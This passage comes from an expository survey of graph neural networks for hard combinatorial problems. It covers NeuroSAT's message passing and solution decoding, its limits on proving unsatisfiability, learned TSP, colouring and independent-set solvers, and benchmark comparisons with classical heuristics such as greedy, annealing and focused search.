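On ordinary random formulas, a network could do well by counting clauses and variables, because formulas with more clauses per variable are less likely to be satisfiable. This doesn't work on paired data. Both formulas in a pair have the same numbers of variables and clauses and the same clause lengths, so a rule based on these numbers gives both the same answer and is right exactly half the time. The number of times a literal occurs can differ within a pair, but only by one, in a formula with about a thousand literal occurrences. Selsam and colleagues also tried a standard recurrent network without the graph structure, and its accuracy was no better than 50% even on its training set.

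### From clauses to a vote

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. An edge connects each literal to every clause that contains it, and a different kind of edge connects each literal to its negation. The small example has four literal nodes and four clause nodes.

All literals start with the same learned vector of 128 numbers, and all clauses start with another. Each iteration then has two stages. The clauses update from their literals, and the literals update from their clauses and their own negations:

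$$x_c^{(t+1)} = U_C\Big(x_c^{(t)},\ \sum_{\ell \in c} M_L\big(x_\ell^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

$$x_\ell^{(t+1)} = U_L\Big(x_\ell^{(t)},\ x_{\bar\ell}^{(t)},\ \sum_{c \ni \ell} M_C\big(x_c^{(t+1)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_c$ is the vector of clause $c$, $x_\ell$ is the vector of literal $\ell$, and $\bar\ell$ is the negation of $\ell$. The message functions are $M_L$ and $M_C$, and the update functions $U_C$ and $U_L$ are recurrent units like the one in the centrality network. The second stage updates the literals' vectors using the clauses' new vectors.

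After T iterations, another small network V turns each literal's vector into a single number, its vote. The average of the 2n votes is the output:

$$y=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\ell} V\big(x_\ell^{(T)}\big).$$

A positive average means "satisfiable" and a negative one "unsatisfiable". Training compares only this average with the correct label, which doesn't include the value of any variable. Selsam and colleagues trained the network with 26 iterations on millions of formulas of 10 to 40 variables.

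Renaming a formula's variables, reordering its clauses, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout doesn't change whether the formula has a solution. NeuroSAT's design builds in these symmetries, so its output doesn't change either.

### Finding solutions to 40-variable formulas

The test formulas all had exactly 40 variables and almost 200 clauses on average.

| Measure | NeuroSAT |
|---|---|
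| Accuracy on all formulas | 85% |
| Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas | 96% |
| Accuracy on satisfiable formulas | 73% |
| Satisfiable formulas with a decoded solution | 70% |

NeuroSAT's 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas shows that it rarely calls one satisfiable, not that it is particularly good at recognising contradictions, because "unsatisfiable" is its default output. For the first several iterations, almost every literal has a weakly negative vote, whether or not the formula has a solution. On satisfiable formulas that the network classifies correctly, a few scattered literals then turn positive, and within a few more iterations all the votes become strongly positive and stay that way. On other formulas, the votes remain weakly negative for as long as the network runs.

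Selsam and colleagues suspected that the switch occurs when the network has found a solution. To test this, they looked for the solution in the literals' vectors. They used k-means clustering to divide the vectors into two groups, with centres $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. They then sorted the variables according to whether

$$\|x_i-\Delta_1\|^2+\|x_{\bar i}-\Delta_2\|^2 < \|x_i-\Delta_2\|^2+\|x_{\bar i}-\Delta_1\|^2,$$

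that is, whether literal i fits better in the first group and its negation in the second, or the reverse. Nothing identifies which group stands for "true", so they tried both possibilities. One of the two was a solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the 73% that the network classified correctly.

This is strong evidence that the network finds solutions. The decoder only splits vectors into two groups and has no access to the clauses, so it could hardly produce an assignment that satisfies almost 200 clauses unless the network had already found that assignment.

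### More iterations and other problems

If NeuroSAT searches for solutions, more iterations should help. On SR formulas with 200 variables, five times as many as in the largest training formulas, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in 26 iterations and 25% in about four times as many iterations. It solved some harder formulas only after hundreds or thousands of iterations. The maze networks also did better with more rounds, but with NeuroSAT a simple check confirms that each decoded solution is correct.

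Selsam and colleagues then tested formulas from other sources. They generated 600 small graphs from six random families, with ten nodes and 17 edges on average, and asked four kinds of question about each:

- whether k colours are enough to give neighbours different colours;
- whether the graph contains a clique, a set of k nodes that are all adjacent to one another;
- whether it has a dominating set, k nodes such that every other node is adjacent to at least one of them;
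- whether it has a vertex cover, k nodes that between them touch every edge.

Translating these questions into logic gave 7,200 formulas, of which 4,888 were satisfiable. The satisfiable formulas had more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable test formulas. NeuroSAT, trained only on random formulas, solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas in 512 iterations.

Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing algorithm for satisfiability, solved none of the graph problems. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT learned a qualitatively different algorithm. That seems right, but survey propagation is a weak baseline here because its main successes are on random formulas. The graphs were also tiny, and some of the problems probably had many solutions. NeuroSAT's 85% success rate therefore shows that it transfers to formulas with a different structure, but gives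 little evidence of how strong its search is.

### No proof of unsatisfiability

NeuroSAT never predicts with confidence that a formula has no solution. Given an unsatisfiable formula, it keeps searching indefinitely and, as Selsam and colleagues note, non-systematically. On the small unsatisfiable example, such a search could try all four assignments repeatedly, each of which leaves one clause false. A complete solver would stop once it derived that variable 1 must be both true and false.

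The same architecture can learn to give a confident "unsatisfiable", but only by a different method. Selsam and colleagues made a second dataset in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. One requires three pigeons to fit into two holes with no more than one pigeon per hole. Each unsatisfiable formula had a satisfiable partner, identical except for one negated literal that removed the contradiction. The network trained on this data, NeuroUNSAT, reached 100% accuracy on test formulas with the same three contradictions. The literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time.

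Selsam and colleagues do not expect this skill to carry over to other contradictions. As far as they know, NeuroUNSAT only memorised particular subgraphs. These pairs also differed in only one literal. Pairing removes crude cues such as the number of clauses, but it did not prevent a shortcut when the same few patterns kept recurring.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, suggest that the difficulty lies in message passing itself. They conjecture that message-passing networks cannot carry out a complete search for a proof, because complete solvers simplify the formula or add clauses as they go, while the network's graph stays fixed. They leave open whether message passing could produce such a proof, and their argument has a gap. Instead of deleting a clause's node, a network could record in the clause's vector that the clause no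 longer matters. It is harder to see where a fixed graph would store an unlimited number of new clauses.

Chen and Yang also describe update rules that could let a network imitate WalkSAT, a classical algorithm that starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables. Their rules flip only one literal per iteration. Choosing that literal requires comparing all the literals in the formula at once, which an ordinary message-passing step cannot do. The construction is therefore stronger evidence that a network can resemble WalkSAT than that it can imitate it exactly.

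Experiments gave similar results on a harder problem, which is to decide whether, for every setting of one group of a formula's variables, some setting of the rest makes the formula true. In *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (2019), networks that had to reason about unsatisfiability in such formulas fitted their training data well but did only slightly better than chance on test data.

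### What kind of search it is

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, decoded an assignment after every iteration and counted its false clauses, both for a re-implementation of NeuroSAT trained on yes-or-no labels and for networks trained to output assignments. All the networks changed many variables at first, and the number of false clauses fell quickly. Later they changed few or none. Progress therefore begins well before the sudden switch in the votes. Selsam and colleagues had seen the true and false literals separate only at the switch, but their plots showed just two directions of a 128-dimensional space.

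Li and colleagues compare this behaviour to GSAT, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly flips whichever variable leaves the fewest false clauses. On the satisfiable example, GSAT might start with variable 1 true and variable 2 false, which leaves two false clauses. Flipping variable 2 then solves the formula. If both variables start false, one clause is false and no single flip reduces that number, so GSAT has to make variable 2 true, which leaves the number unchanged, before it flips variable 1. Unlike GSAT, the networks change many variables at once. They can also get stuck on an assignment that still has false clauses.

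The same benchmark tested whether networks behave like clause learning, the method behind most modern complete solvers. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Li and colleagues added these learned clauses to their formulas in advance, which lets a clause-learning solver finish within a few steps. On augmented SR formulas with 40 to 200 variables, NeuroSAT reached 100% accuracy when its training formulas also contained learned clauses, but only 84.6% when they did not. (The caption of the results table reverses the two conditions, but the accompanying text supports this reading.) A network that had learned to do clause learning from plain formulas should have found the augmented formulas easy. However, the comparison is not a clean test, because the added clauses also made the test formulas unlike the plain ones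 used in training.

In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) first removed the vote and instead classified a formula as satisfiable if its literal vectors fell cleanly enough into two clusters. Accuracy stayed at 85%. This fits the view that a positive vote mainly indicates that the vectors have separated, although the two methods could still disagree on individual formulas.

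They also found that much of the original network was unnecessary. Their version had no message networks and used vectors of 16 numbers instead of 128. They trained it on only 10,000 formulas, starting with small ones and gradually adding larger ones. It reached 85% accuracy in 34 minutes, while an implementation of the original took more than five hours on the same data.

Hůla and colleagues propose that the network does something like semidefinite relaxation, a technique for making as many clauses true as possible. The technique represents each variable i by a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$ of length 1 and the value "true" by another such vector, $\mathbf{y}_0$. A variable counts as true if its vector points in roughly the same direction as $\mathbf{y}_0$. The clause (1 or 2) then has the score

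$$\tfrac34+\tfrac14\big(\mathbf{y}_0\cdot\mathbf{y}_1+\mathbf{y}_0\cdot\mathbf{y}_2-\mathbf{y}_1\cdot\mathbf{y}_2\big).$$

If every vector points along $\mathbf{y}_0$ or directly against it, a clause's score is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Negating a literal flips the sign of its variable's vector. A solver starts with random vectors and moves them to increase the total score over all clauses.

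For the unsatisfiable example, the four scores add up to exactly 3 wherever the vectors point, so nothing draws them in any direction. For its satisfiable partner the total is

$$3+\tfrac12\big(\mathbf{y}_0\cdot\mathbf{y}_2+\mathbf{y}_1\cdot\mathbf{y}_2\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 4 only when all three vectors coincide, so that both variables are true. The resemblance to NeuroSAT is clear, since in both cases the vectors separate into a true group and a false group when the formula has a solution.

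To test the comparison, Hůla and colleagues calculated this score from the network's own vectors on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. In the examples they show, the score rose over the iterations but stayed below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Further optimisation closed most of the gap, mainly by changing how the vectors lay relative to $\mathbf{y}_0$. The network has no explicit vector for "true", so they estimated $\mathbf{y}_0$ from its solutions.

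A rising score is weak evidence for this technique, because almost any method that gradually makes more clauses true would tend to raise it. Hůla and colleagues say the precise mechanism is still unknown. They also compared the network with belief propagation, which sends messages over the same kind of graph to estimate how often each variable is true among all solutions. The network solved 80% of the satisfiable 40-variable formulas and belief propagation solved 42%, so the network was not simply running belief propagation.

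The comparison led to better results. NeuroSAT starts all literals with the same vector, but Hůla and colleagues used random starting vectors, much as a semidefinite solver does, and different starts often led to different solutions. Using 32 starts per formula raised the share solved from 80% to 89%. They also borrowed decimation from belief propagation. This method fixes the variables whose values look most certain, simplifies the formula and runs the network again. They solved 94% of formulas with 16 starts followed by one round of decimation. The same combination raised the share of 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles solved from 17.5% to 51.5%.

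Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, replicated the training on yes-or-no labels with a similar network. A random assignment left about 21 clauses of a 40-variable formula false. Assignments decoded from their network left an average of 1.3 false in satisfiable formulas and 2.6 in unsatisfiable ones. An unsatisfiable SR formula always has an assignment that leaves only one clause false, because the clauses before the last one have a solution. The network therefore gets close to the best assignment even where no solution exists, which supports the idea that it searches for an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible. Mojžíšek and colleagues also saw their networks get stuck in local optima, assignments that small changes cannot improve. In this respect the networks differ from standard semidefinite relaxation, which doesn't have this problem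 until it converts its vectors back into truth values.

| 40-variable formulas | Training formulas | Accuracy of yes-or-no answers | Satisfiable formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selsam and colleagues | millions | 85% | 70% |
| Hůla and colleagues, one start | 10,000 | 85% | 80% |
| Mojžíšek and colleagues | 50,000 | 83.9% | 59.2% |

The yes-or-no accuracy varies very little. The share of formulas solved varies more, partly because Hůla and colleagues ran their network for 100 iterations. Li and colleagues report 96% accuracy for their version on formulas of 10 to 40 variables. The table leaves that figure out because smaller formulas are easier.

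### Where the search stops working

Performance falls steeply as formulas grow. Mojžíšek and colleagues also trained a network directly on assignments, using formulas of up to 40 variables. With at most 100 iterations, it solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 48% with 100, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Any search with a fixed time limit does worse on larger formulas, so the decline alone isn't evidence that the network failed to learn a search procedure. But a second network, trained on formulas of up to 100 variables, solved 36.5% of those with 400 variables under the same limit. The limit therefore doesn't fully explain the first network's decline, and the procedure it learned was less suited to large formulas than the second network's. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the second network solved more of the formulas with 200 variables (68%) than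 of those with 100 (59%), which should be easier.

Li and colleagues also found that networks transferred poorly to larger formulas and, in most cases, to other kinds of formula. Networks trained on SR formulas transferred best, which supports the paired design. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that classical algorithms still do better than such networks on hard random formulas.

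NeuroSAT cannot distinguish some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, however long it is trained or run. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a simple pair with three variables. One formula requires variables 1 and 3 to be equal and variable 2 to differ from both. Setting 1 and 3 to true and 2 to false satisfies it. The other requires 1 and 3 to be equal, 1 and 2 to differ, and 2 and 3 to be equal, which is impossible. When both formulas are written as clauses, every clause contains two literals and every literal appears in exactly two clauses. All literals therefore have identical computation trees, so NeuroSAT must give both formulas the same answer.

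Peltonen and Wattenhofer also prove that more powerful networks, which keep vectors for groups of nodes instead of single nodes, have the same limitation on larger formulas. For any fixed group size, there is a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one that these networks cannot distinguish. The cause is symmetry, not the difficulty of deciding satisfiability. Satisfiability is also NP-complete for formulas whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges, yet groups of four nodes are enough to distinguish all such formulas.

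To see how often symmetry matters in practice, the researchers took satisfiable formulas and required all literals that message passing cannot separate to have the same truth value. A formula passed this test if it still had a solution. If it failed, no plain message-passing network could output a solution, but passing doesn't mean that a network will find one. Almost all the random formulas passed, usually after three or four rounds of message passing, so symmetry can explain few of NeuroSAT's errors on such formulas. Only 234 of 448 formulas from international solver competitions passed. Random starting vectors, which Hůla and colleagues used, can separate literals that plain message passing cannot.

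Small changes can also cause failures on otherwise familiar formulas. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, altered formulas in ways that provably leave the correct answer unchanged. In a satisfiable formula, they could add or remove literals as long as a known solution still made every clause true. In the small satisfiable example, not-1 can be removed from (not-1 or 2) because 2 is true in the solution. In an unsatisfiable formula, they could remove literals as long as no clause became empty.

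Geisler and colleagues changed formulas in the ways that most increased NeuroSAT's error, and found that small changes easily fooled it. Training on altered formulas made it more robust. Because they searched for the worst changes, the failures can't be used to estimate its error rate on ordinary new formulas. The failures also don't prove that NeuroSAT relies on a shortcut, because removing literals can eliminate most of a formula's solutions while keeping the known one, which would make the formula harder for any local search.

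## Colouring, tours and other hard problems against classical solvers

Any network with a limited number of steps, like any fast classical algorithm, will probably fail on some satisfiability formulas. Each message-passing step takes work roughly proportional to the number of edges, so if the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the instance (in proportion to n or n², say), the total running time does too. If such a network solved every instance of an NP-complete problem, P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this, though nobody has disproved it. Failure on some instances is therefore weak evidence against a learned procedure. A fairer test is whether the network keeps up with simple heuristics, which are fast methods without a guarantee, as instances get larger and harder.

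Training data are a further obstacle. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that, unless NP equals coNP, no polynomial-time generator of labelled instances can cover all of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem. The generator's random choices serve as a short proof of each label, including each "no". Most researchers believe that some "no" instances have no short proof, and the generator can never produce those with a label. In a case study on database queries, a network scored 94% on new instances from its training generator but did worse on two test sets labelled by an exact solver.

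### Is there a tour this short?

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Its decision version is to decide whether any tour is no longer than a target length C. In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the decision version. The network has a vector for each city and edge, and it computes each edge's initial vector from the edge's length and C. After 32 rounds of messages between cities and edges, it computes a score from each edge's vector and averages the scores to answer yes or no, much as NeuroSAT does with literals.

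The researchers generated about a million graphs, each from 20 to 40 random points in a square, and used Concorde, an exact classical solver, to find the length C* of each graph's shortest tour. As with NeuroSAT's paired formulas, each graph gave two training questions: whether a tour exists within a target length of 1.02C* (yes) and within 0.98C* (no). The table gives the accuracy on new graphs of the same size, for several gaps between target and optimum. For the "random metric" graphs, the researchers drew edge lengths at random, then replaced each with the shortest-path distance between its ends, so that no detour is shorter than a direct edge.

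| Kind of graph | Gap of 1% | Gap of 2% | Gap of 5% | Gap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 66% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Random metric | 57% | 64% | 82% | 96% |
| Unrelated random lengths | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With unrelated random lengths, the network did no better than giving every question the same answer. On larger sets of points, accuracy at the 2% gap fell steadily to 50% at about 75 cities, while accuracy at the 10% gap stayed above 95%. The network also answered yes more readily as graphs grew. Its cut-off for answering yes had probably drifted down by a few per cent, enough to put both 2% questions on the same side but not both 10% questions.

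We would expect a drifting cut-off from a network that estimates the tour's length without searching for the tour. For random points, the best tour's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of cities, so a formula based on that number and a few typical distances might estimate it quite well. Prates and colleagues did not test such a formula. They estimated tour lengths by searching for the target length at which the network's answer changed, and came within 1.5% of the optimum on average. On nine standard instances with 16 to 105 cities, the estimates ranged from 27% below the optimum, which is shorter than any possible tour, to 6% above it.

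The baselines were nearest neighbour, which always travels to the closest unvisited city, and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a tour and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. On average, nearest neighbour's tours were 20.2% longer than the best and simulated annealing's were 6.7% longer. The network correctly answered yes more often than either heuristic found a tour within the target. This comparison counts only questions whose answer is yes, so it favours a network that tends to answer yes. Each heuristic also backs its answer with an actual tour. Concorde, the strongest classical solver, supplied the labels and was not a baseline.

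Geisler and colleagues tested the same network by adding cities in places where the new best tour is known. Inserting a city Z between neighbours P and Q on the old best tour adds a detour of

$$w_{PZ}+w_{ZQ}-w_{PQ}.$$

If no other pair of cities gives as small a detour, the result is the new best tour. Removing Z from any competing tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old best one, and the competing tour's detour through Z is at least as long. Small changes of this kind easily caused the network to make errors.

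Later networks output tours, which makes the comparison simpler. LEHD, which builds a tour one city at a time, came within 0.72% of the optimum on a standard set of random instances. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave LEHD an hour for each of 29 established instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the average gap was 10%. On 19 harder instances with up to ten million cities, the average gap was 77%. The 77% reflects both poor tours and missing ones, because an instance without an answer counts as a gap of 100%.

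Learning did help in their tests. A simple heuristic called 2-opt, which repeatedly replaces two edges of a tour with two shorter ones, left a gap of 20.09% on the easier set. DIFUSCO, which combines 2-opt with a neural network, reduced the gap to 4.19%, but the classical solver LKH-3 left a gap of 0.03%.

### How many colours does a graph need?

Lemos, Prates and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*, built a similar network to decide whether C colours are enough to give all neighbouring vertices different colours. The colours have vectors too, and exchange messages with every vertex. They trained the network on pairs of graphs with 40 to 60 vertices. The graphs in each pair differed by a single edge, which raised the number of colours needed from C to C + 1. The network reached 82% accuracy.

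To find the fewest colours a graph needs, the researchers tested 2, 3, 4 and so on until the network predicted that the number was enough. On new graphs from the training distribution, the result was off by 0.25 colours on average. Tabucol, a classical local search, was off by 0.29, and a greedy method that gives each vertex the first available colour was off by 1.55.

On 20 graphs from a colouring competition, with up to 561 vertices, the network instead did worse than both heuristics. Tabucol found the exact number of colours needed for 11 graphs and the greedy method for 7. The network found it for 4 according to the paper's text, or 5 according to its table. For nine graphs its answer was too low, such as 6 colours for a graph that needs 9. Neither heuristic can make that mistake, because each outputs an actual colouring.

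| Exact answers on other graph families | Network | Tabucol | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with a few high-degree nodes | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | 90% | 77% | 9% |
| Holme–Kim | 54% | 76% | 100% |

No single heuristic is a sufficient baseline here, because greedy colouring fails on nearly all graphs in one family and succeeds on all graphs in another. Tabucol's 93% on trees suggests that it was poorly configured, since any tree can be coloured by alternating two colours outwards from any vertex.

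NeuroSAT's vectors contained a solution for 70% of satisfiable formulas. Lemos and colleagues looked for colourings in the same way, by sorting the vertex vectors into C clusters, one per colour, for 1,024 graphs that the network had correctly classified as colourable. Only three of the clusterings were valid colourings. Clusters had fewer conflicts when the network was more confident, so the vectors carry information about colourings. But the network seems to answer yes when a rough colouring has few enough conflicts, which would explain why it so often underestimates the number of colours a graph needs.

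### The dispute over independent sets

An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. In 2022 Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a "physics-inspired" graph network for this and related problems. It gives each node i a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts its weights to minimise

$$-\sum_i x_i + P\sum_{uv} x_u x_v,$$

where the second sum runs over all edges. The first term rewards each chosen node and the second charges a penalty P for each edge with both ends chosen. There are no training examples. The network starts afresh on every graph, so it is closer to a classical optimiser than to a learned algorithm that carries over to new instances.

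Its designers reported that it "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and handles graphs with a million nodes. But for independent sets, they had compared it with only one algorithm, whose running time grew roughly as n³. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) compared it with a much simpler algorithm, degree-based greedy, which repeatedly picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes it and its neighbours. On the four-node graph with edges s–a, s–b, a–b and b–c, degree-based greedy picks c, deletes b, and then picks s or a, which gives a largest possible set.

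Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi compared a greedy algorithm with a graph neural network at finding large independent sets in random graphs where all nodes have degree 3 or all have degree 5. Greedy found larger sets for both degrees, by 6% for degree 5. Running on a laptop, it was more than 10,000 times faster on graphs with a million nodes. They called greedy a minimal benchmark, because better classical methods exist. For degree 3, simulated annealing found sets 0.984 times the size of a theoretical upper bound, and the true optimum is probably about 0.990 times that bound. Such graphs are therefore easy, so they proposed testing on degrees above 16, where large independent sets split into separate clusters that are hard to move between.

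In their reply to the comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that sparse random graphs suit greedy methods and have little in common with real-world networks. They pointed to results within about 1% of the best known on dense graphs for another problem, maximum cut, and to colouring experiments that suggested their neural networks could beat greedy on dense graphs. They also changed the type of layer and raised P from 2 to 10, which improved the network's quality to about 0.947 for degree 3, level with greedy, though a small gap remained for degree 5. After they rewrote an inefficient final check, the running time grew as $n^{0.8}$, compared with $n^{1.15}$ for greedy.

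The objection about representative graphs is reasonable, but in the new results the network only matches the minimal benchmark on the easier of the two cases, and it remains well short of annealing. The running-time argument is weaker because it compares growth rates rather than running times on the same graph. Growth slower than n also cannot continue indefinitely, since writing down an answer for n nodes takes time proportional to n. The low exponent probably reflects unused capacity on the graphics processor at the sizes tested.

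There is also a theoretical reason to expect graph neural networks to perform poorly on some random problems. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (2023) points to the overlap gap property, which means that any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. This property is a known barrier to local algorithms, whose decision at each node depends only on a bounded neighbourhood. Networks with a fixed number of message-passing steps are local in this sense. Most of the proofs apply to graphs of very high degree, so they do not settle the case of degree 3 or 5.

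### A learned solver that resembles greedy

Newer solvers do learn from training graphs. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) tested several of them under favourable conditions, training each on 4,000 random graphs with the same size and density as the test graphs. The table shows the average sizes of the independent sets found. KaMIS is a leading classical solver that combines greedy choices, local search and rules for simplifying the graph.

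| Nodes, average degree | Greedy | KaMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 |
| 1,000, 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| 3,000, 30 | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 449.0 | 413.4 |

LwD clearly beats greedy but is clearly behind KaMIS. LTFT, which picks one node at a time and never reverses a choice, scores about the same as greedy. Wu and colleagues found that on most graphs with an average degree of 30 or more, LTFT picked a node with the smallest remaining degree in over 85% of rounds. Where it did so less often, its results were worse than greedy's. Training apparently produced an approximate version of the greedy rule, using far more computation than greedy itself needs.

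For solvers that do not build their sets in order, the researchers constructed an order afterwards. They repeatedly removed the lowest-degree member of the finished set, along with its neighbours, and recorded how often that member also had the lowest degree of any node left in the graph. The sets from KaMIS and LwD departed from the greedy rule in the first third of this order and mostly followed it later. DIFUSCO's sets rarely followed it at any stage. Because this order is reconstructed from the finished set, it is weaker evidence of how a solver works than LTFT's actual choices.

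Without the greedy algorithm in the table, readers could have mistaken LTFT's scores for evidence of a sophisticated learned strategy. To rule this out, a comparison needs a strong baseline that takes little compute. It also needs hard instances, since almost any procedure succeeds on easy ones, and comparable running times, because a slower method may win just by trying more candidates.

### A benchmark of hard random problems

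Skenderi and colleagues, including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, built their 2026 benchmark along these lines. It has four families of random instances. The 3-SAT and 4-SAT formulas have three and four randomly chosen literals per clause, respectively. The 3-colouring and 5-colouring problems ask for a colouring of a random graph with three and five colours. Training instances have 16 to 256 variables or nodes, and test instances have up to 16,384.

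Difficulty depends mainly on the number of constraints per variable. When there are many variables, almost every 3-SAT formula with fewer than 4.267 clauses per variable is satisfiable, and almost none with more is. This satisfiability threshold is 9.931 for 4-SAT. In colouring, it is an average degree of 4.687 for three colours and 13.669 for five. Far below the threshold, solutions are plentiful. Closer to it, they split into separate clusters, and local search easily gets stuck. Classical algorithms can still solve 3-SAT formulas quite near the threshold, but no known algorithm gets very close in 4-SAT. The benchmark therefore includes 4-SAT and 5-colouring, which earlier tests of neural solvers had mostly left out.

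The researchers tested three networks. The first is NeuroSAT with a different training target. Each variable receives a value $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$-\sum_c \log V_c,$$

where $V_c$ is close to 1 if clause c is nearly true. For the clause (1 or not-2), for example, $V_c = 1-(1-x_1)x_2$. This needs no labels. A version trained to reproduce a solver's assignments did much worse, perhaps because a formula can have many solutions and the solver's choice among them is arbitrary. The second network, QuerySAT, proposes an assignment at every step and receives the resulting loss and its gradient as input to the next step. The third is the physics-inspired network, with its output fed back as input, which again starts afresh on each graph.

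The classical solvers in the comparison included simulated annealing and focused Metropolis search. Focused Metropolis search picks a random false clause, then a random variable in it, and flips the variable if this does not increase the number of false clauses. Otherwise it flips the variable with a probability that shrinks as the increase gets larger. For colouring, it picks an edge whose ends share a colour and tries a new colour at one end. The table shows the percentage of solvable instances that each method solved, counting an instance as solvable if any method found a solution.

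| Problem and network | Network, N ≤ 256 | Annealing, N ≤ 256 | Network, N = 512 and 1,024 | Annealing, N = 512 and 1,024 | Focused search, N = 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, NeuroSAT | 84 | 99 | 71 | 95 | 99.8 |
| 3-SAT, QuerySAT | 92 | 99 | 90 | 95 | 99.8 |
| 4-SAT, NeuroSAT | 48 | 83 | 15 | 81 | 98.6 |
| 4-SAT, QuerySAT | 67 | 83 | 60 | 81 | 98.6 |
| 3-colouring, physics-inspired | 92 | 90 | 70 | 73 | 99.1 |
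| 5-colouring, physics-inspired | 69 | 75 | 61 | 75 | 97.6 |

A network slightly beats annealing on small 3-colouring instances, so a test limited to those would have looked like a success. NeuroSAT's decline on 4-SAT, from 48% to 15%, is the steepest in the table. QuerySAT was also tested on the colouring problems, translated into logic, and solved only 22% of each kind on the larger graphs. NeuroSAT's earlier success on translated graph problems was on graphs of about ten nodes.

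When the networks failed on 4-SAT formulas of up to 256 variables, they left on average fewer than 0.3% of clauses false, about as few as the classical methods did. These averages cover different formulas for each method, but they suggest that the networks can find nearly correct assignments and have trouble satisfying the last few clauses.

Skenderi and colleagues also estimated how many constraints each method can handle as N becomes large. They plotted each method's success rate against constraint density for several values of N and looked for the density where the curves cross. Below that density, the success rate does not fall as instances get larger.

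| Estimated limit | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3-colouring | 5-colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | – | – |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| Physics-inspired network | – | – | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Focused search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Satisfiability threshold | 4.267 | 9.931 | 4.687 | 13.669 |

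QuerySAT matches annealing on 3-SAT but falls behind it on 4-SAT. Although the network was trained on formulas with at most 256 variables, its procedure carries over to larger ones up to a certain density. Focused search remains effective at higher densities.

### Letting the running time grow

Too few iterations could explain poor results on large instances, so the researchers compared different limits for NeuroSAT on 3-SAT. It did badly with 32 iterations and much better with 512. With 2N iterations it did about as well as with 512, which is at least 2N for every size compared. The researchers used 2N for both NeuroSAT and QuerySAT in the main tests. The overlap-gap argument does not apply to networks run this way, because it assumes that the number of iterations stays fixed as the graph grows. The classical methods still did better, so too few iterations cannot fully explain the networks'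 poor results.

The networks did worse than the classical methods despite using more computing time. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134, while annealing and focused search took about 2 seconds each. On 5-colouring, the physics-inspired network took 108 seconds on a graphics processor, while focused search took 0.02 seconds on an ordinary processor. The physics-inspired network's time includes training, but the times for NeuroSAT and QuerySAT don't. The researchers also prepared focused search for each problem, but only by choosing one number, its tolerance for harmful flips.

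The time a search needs depends on how tightly constrained the instance is, as well as on N. The researchers ran focused search without a time limit on graphs they had built to be 5-colourable. At an average degree of 12.5, the typical number of iterations levelled off as graphs grew. At 13.0 it grew almost in proportion to N, and at 13.5 it grew faster than any polynomial over the sizes tested. A limit of 2N iterations is therefore more than enough for some instances and far too low for others, unless the network has learned a better search than this one.

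## Breadth-first search and shortest paths taught step by step

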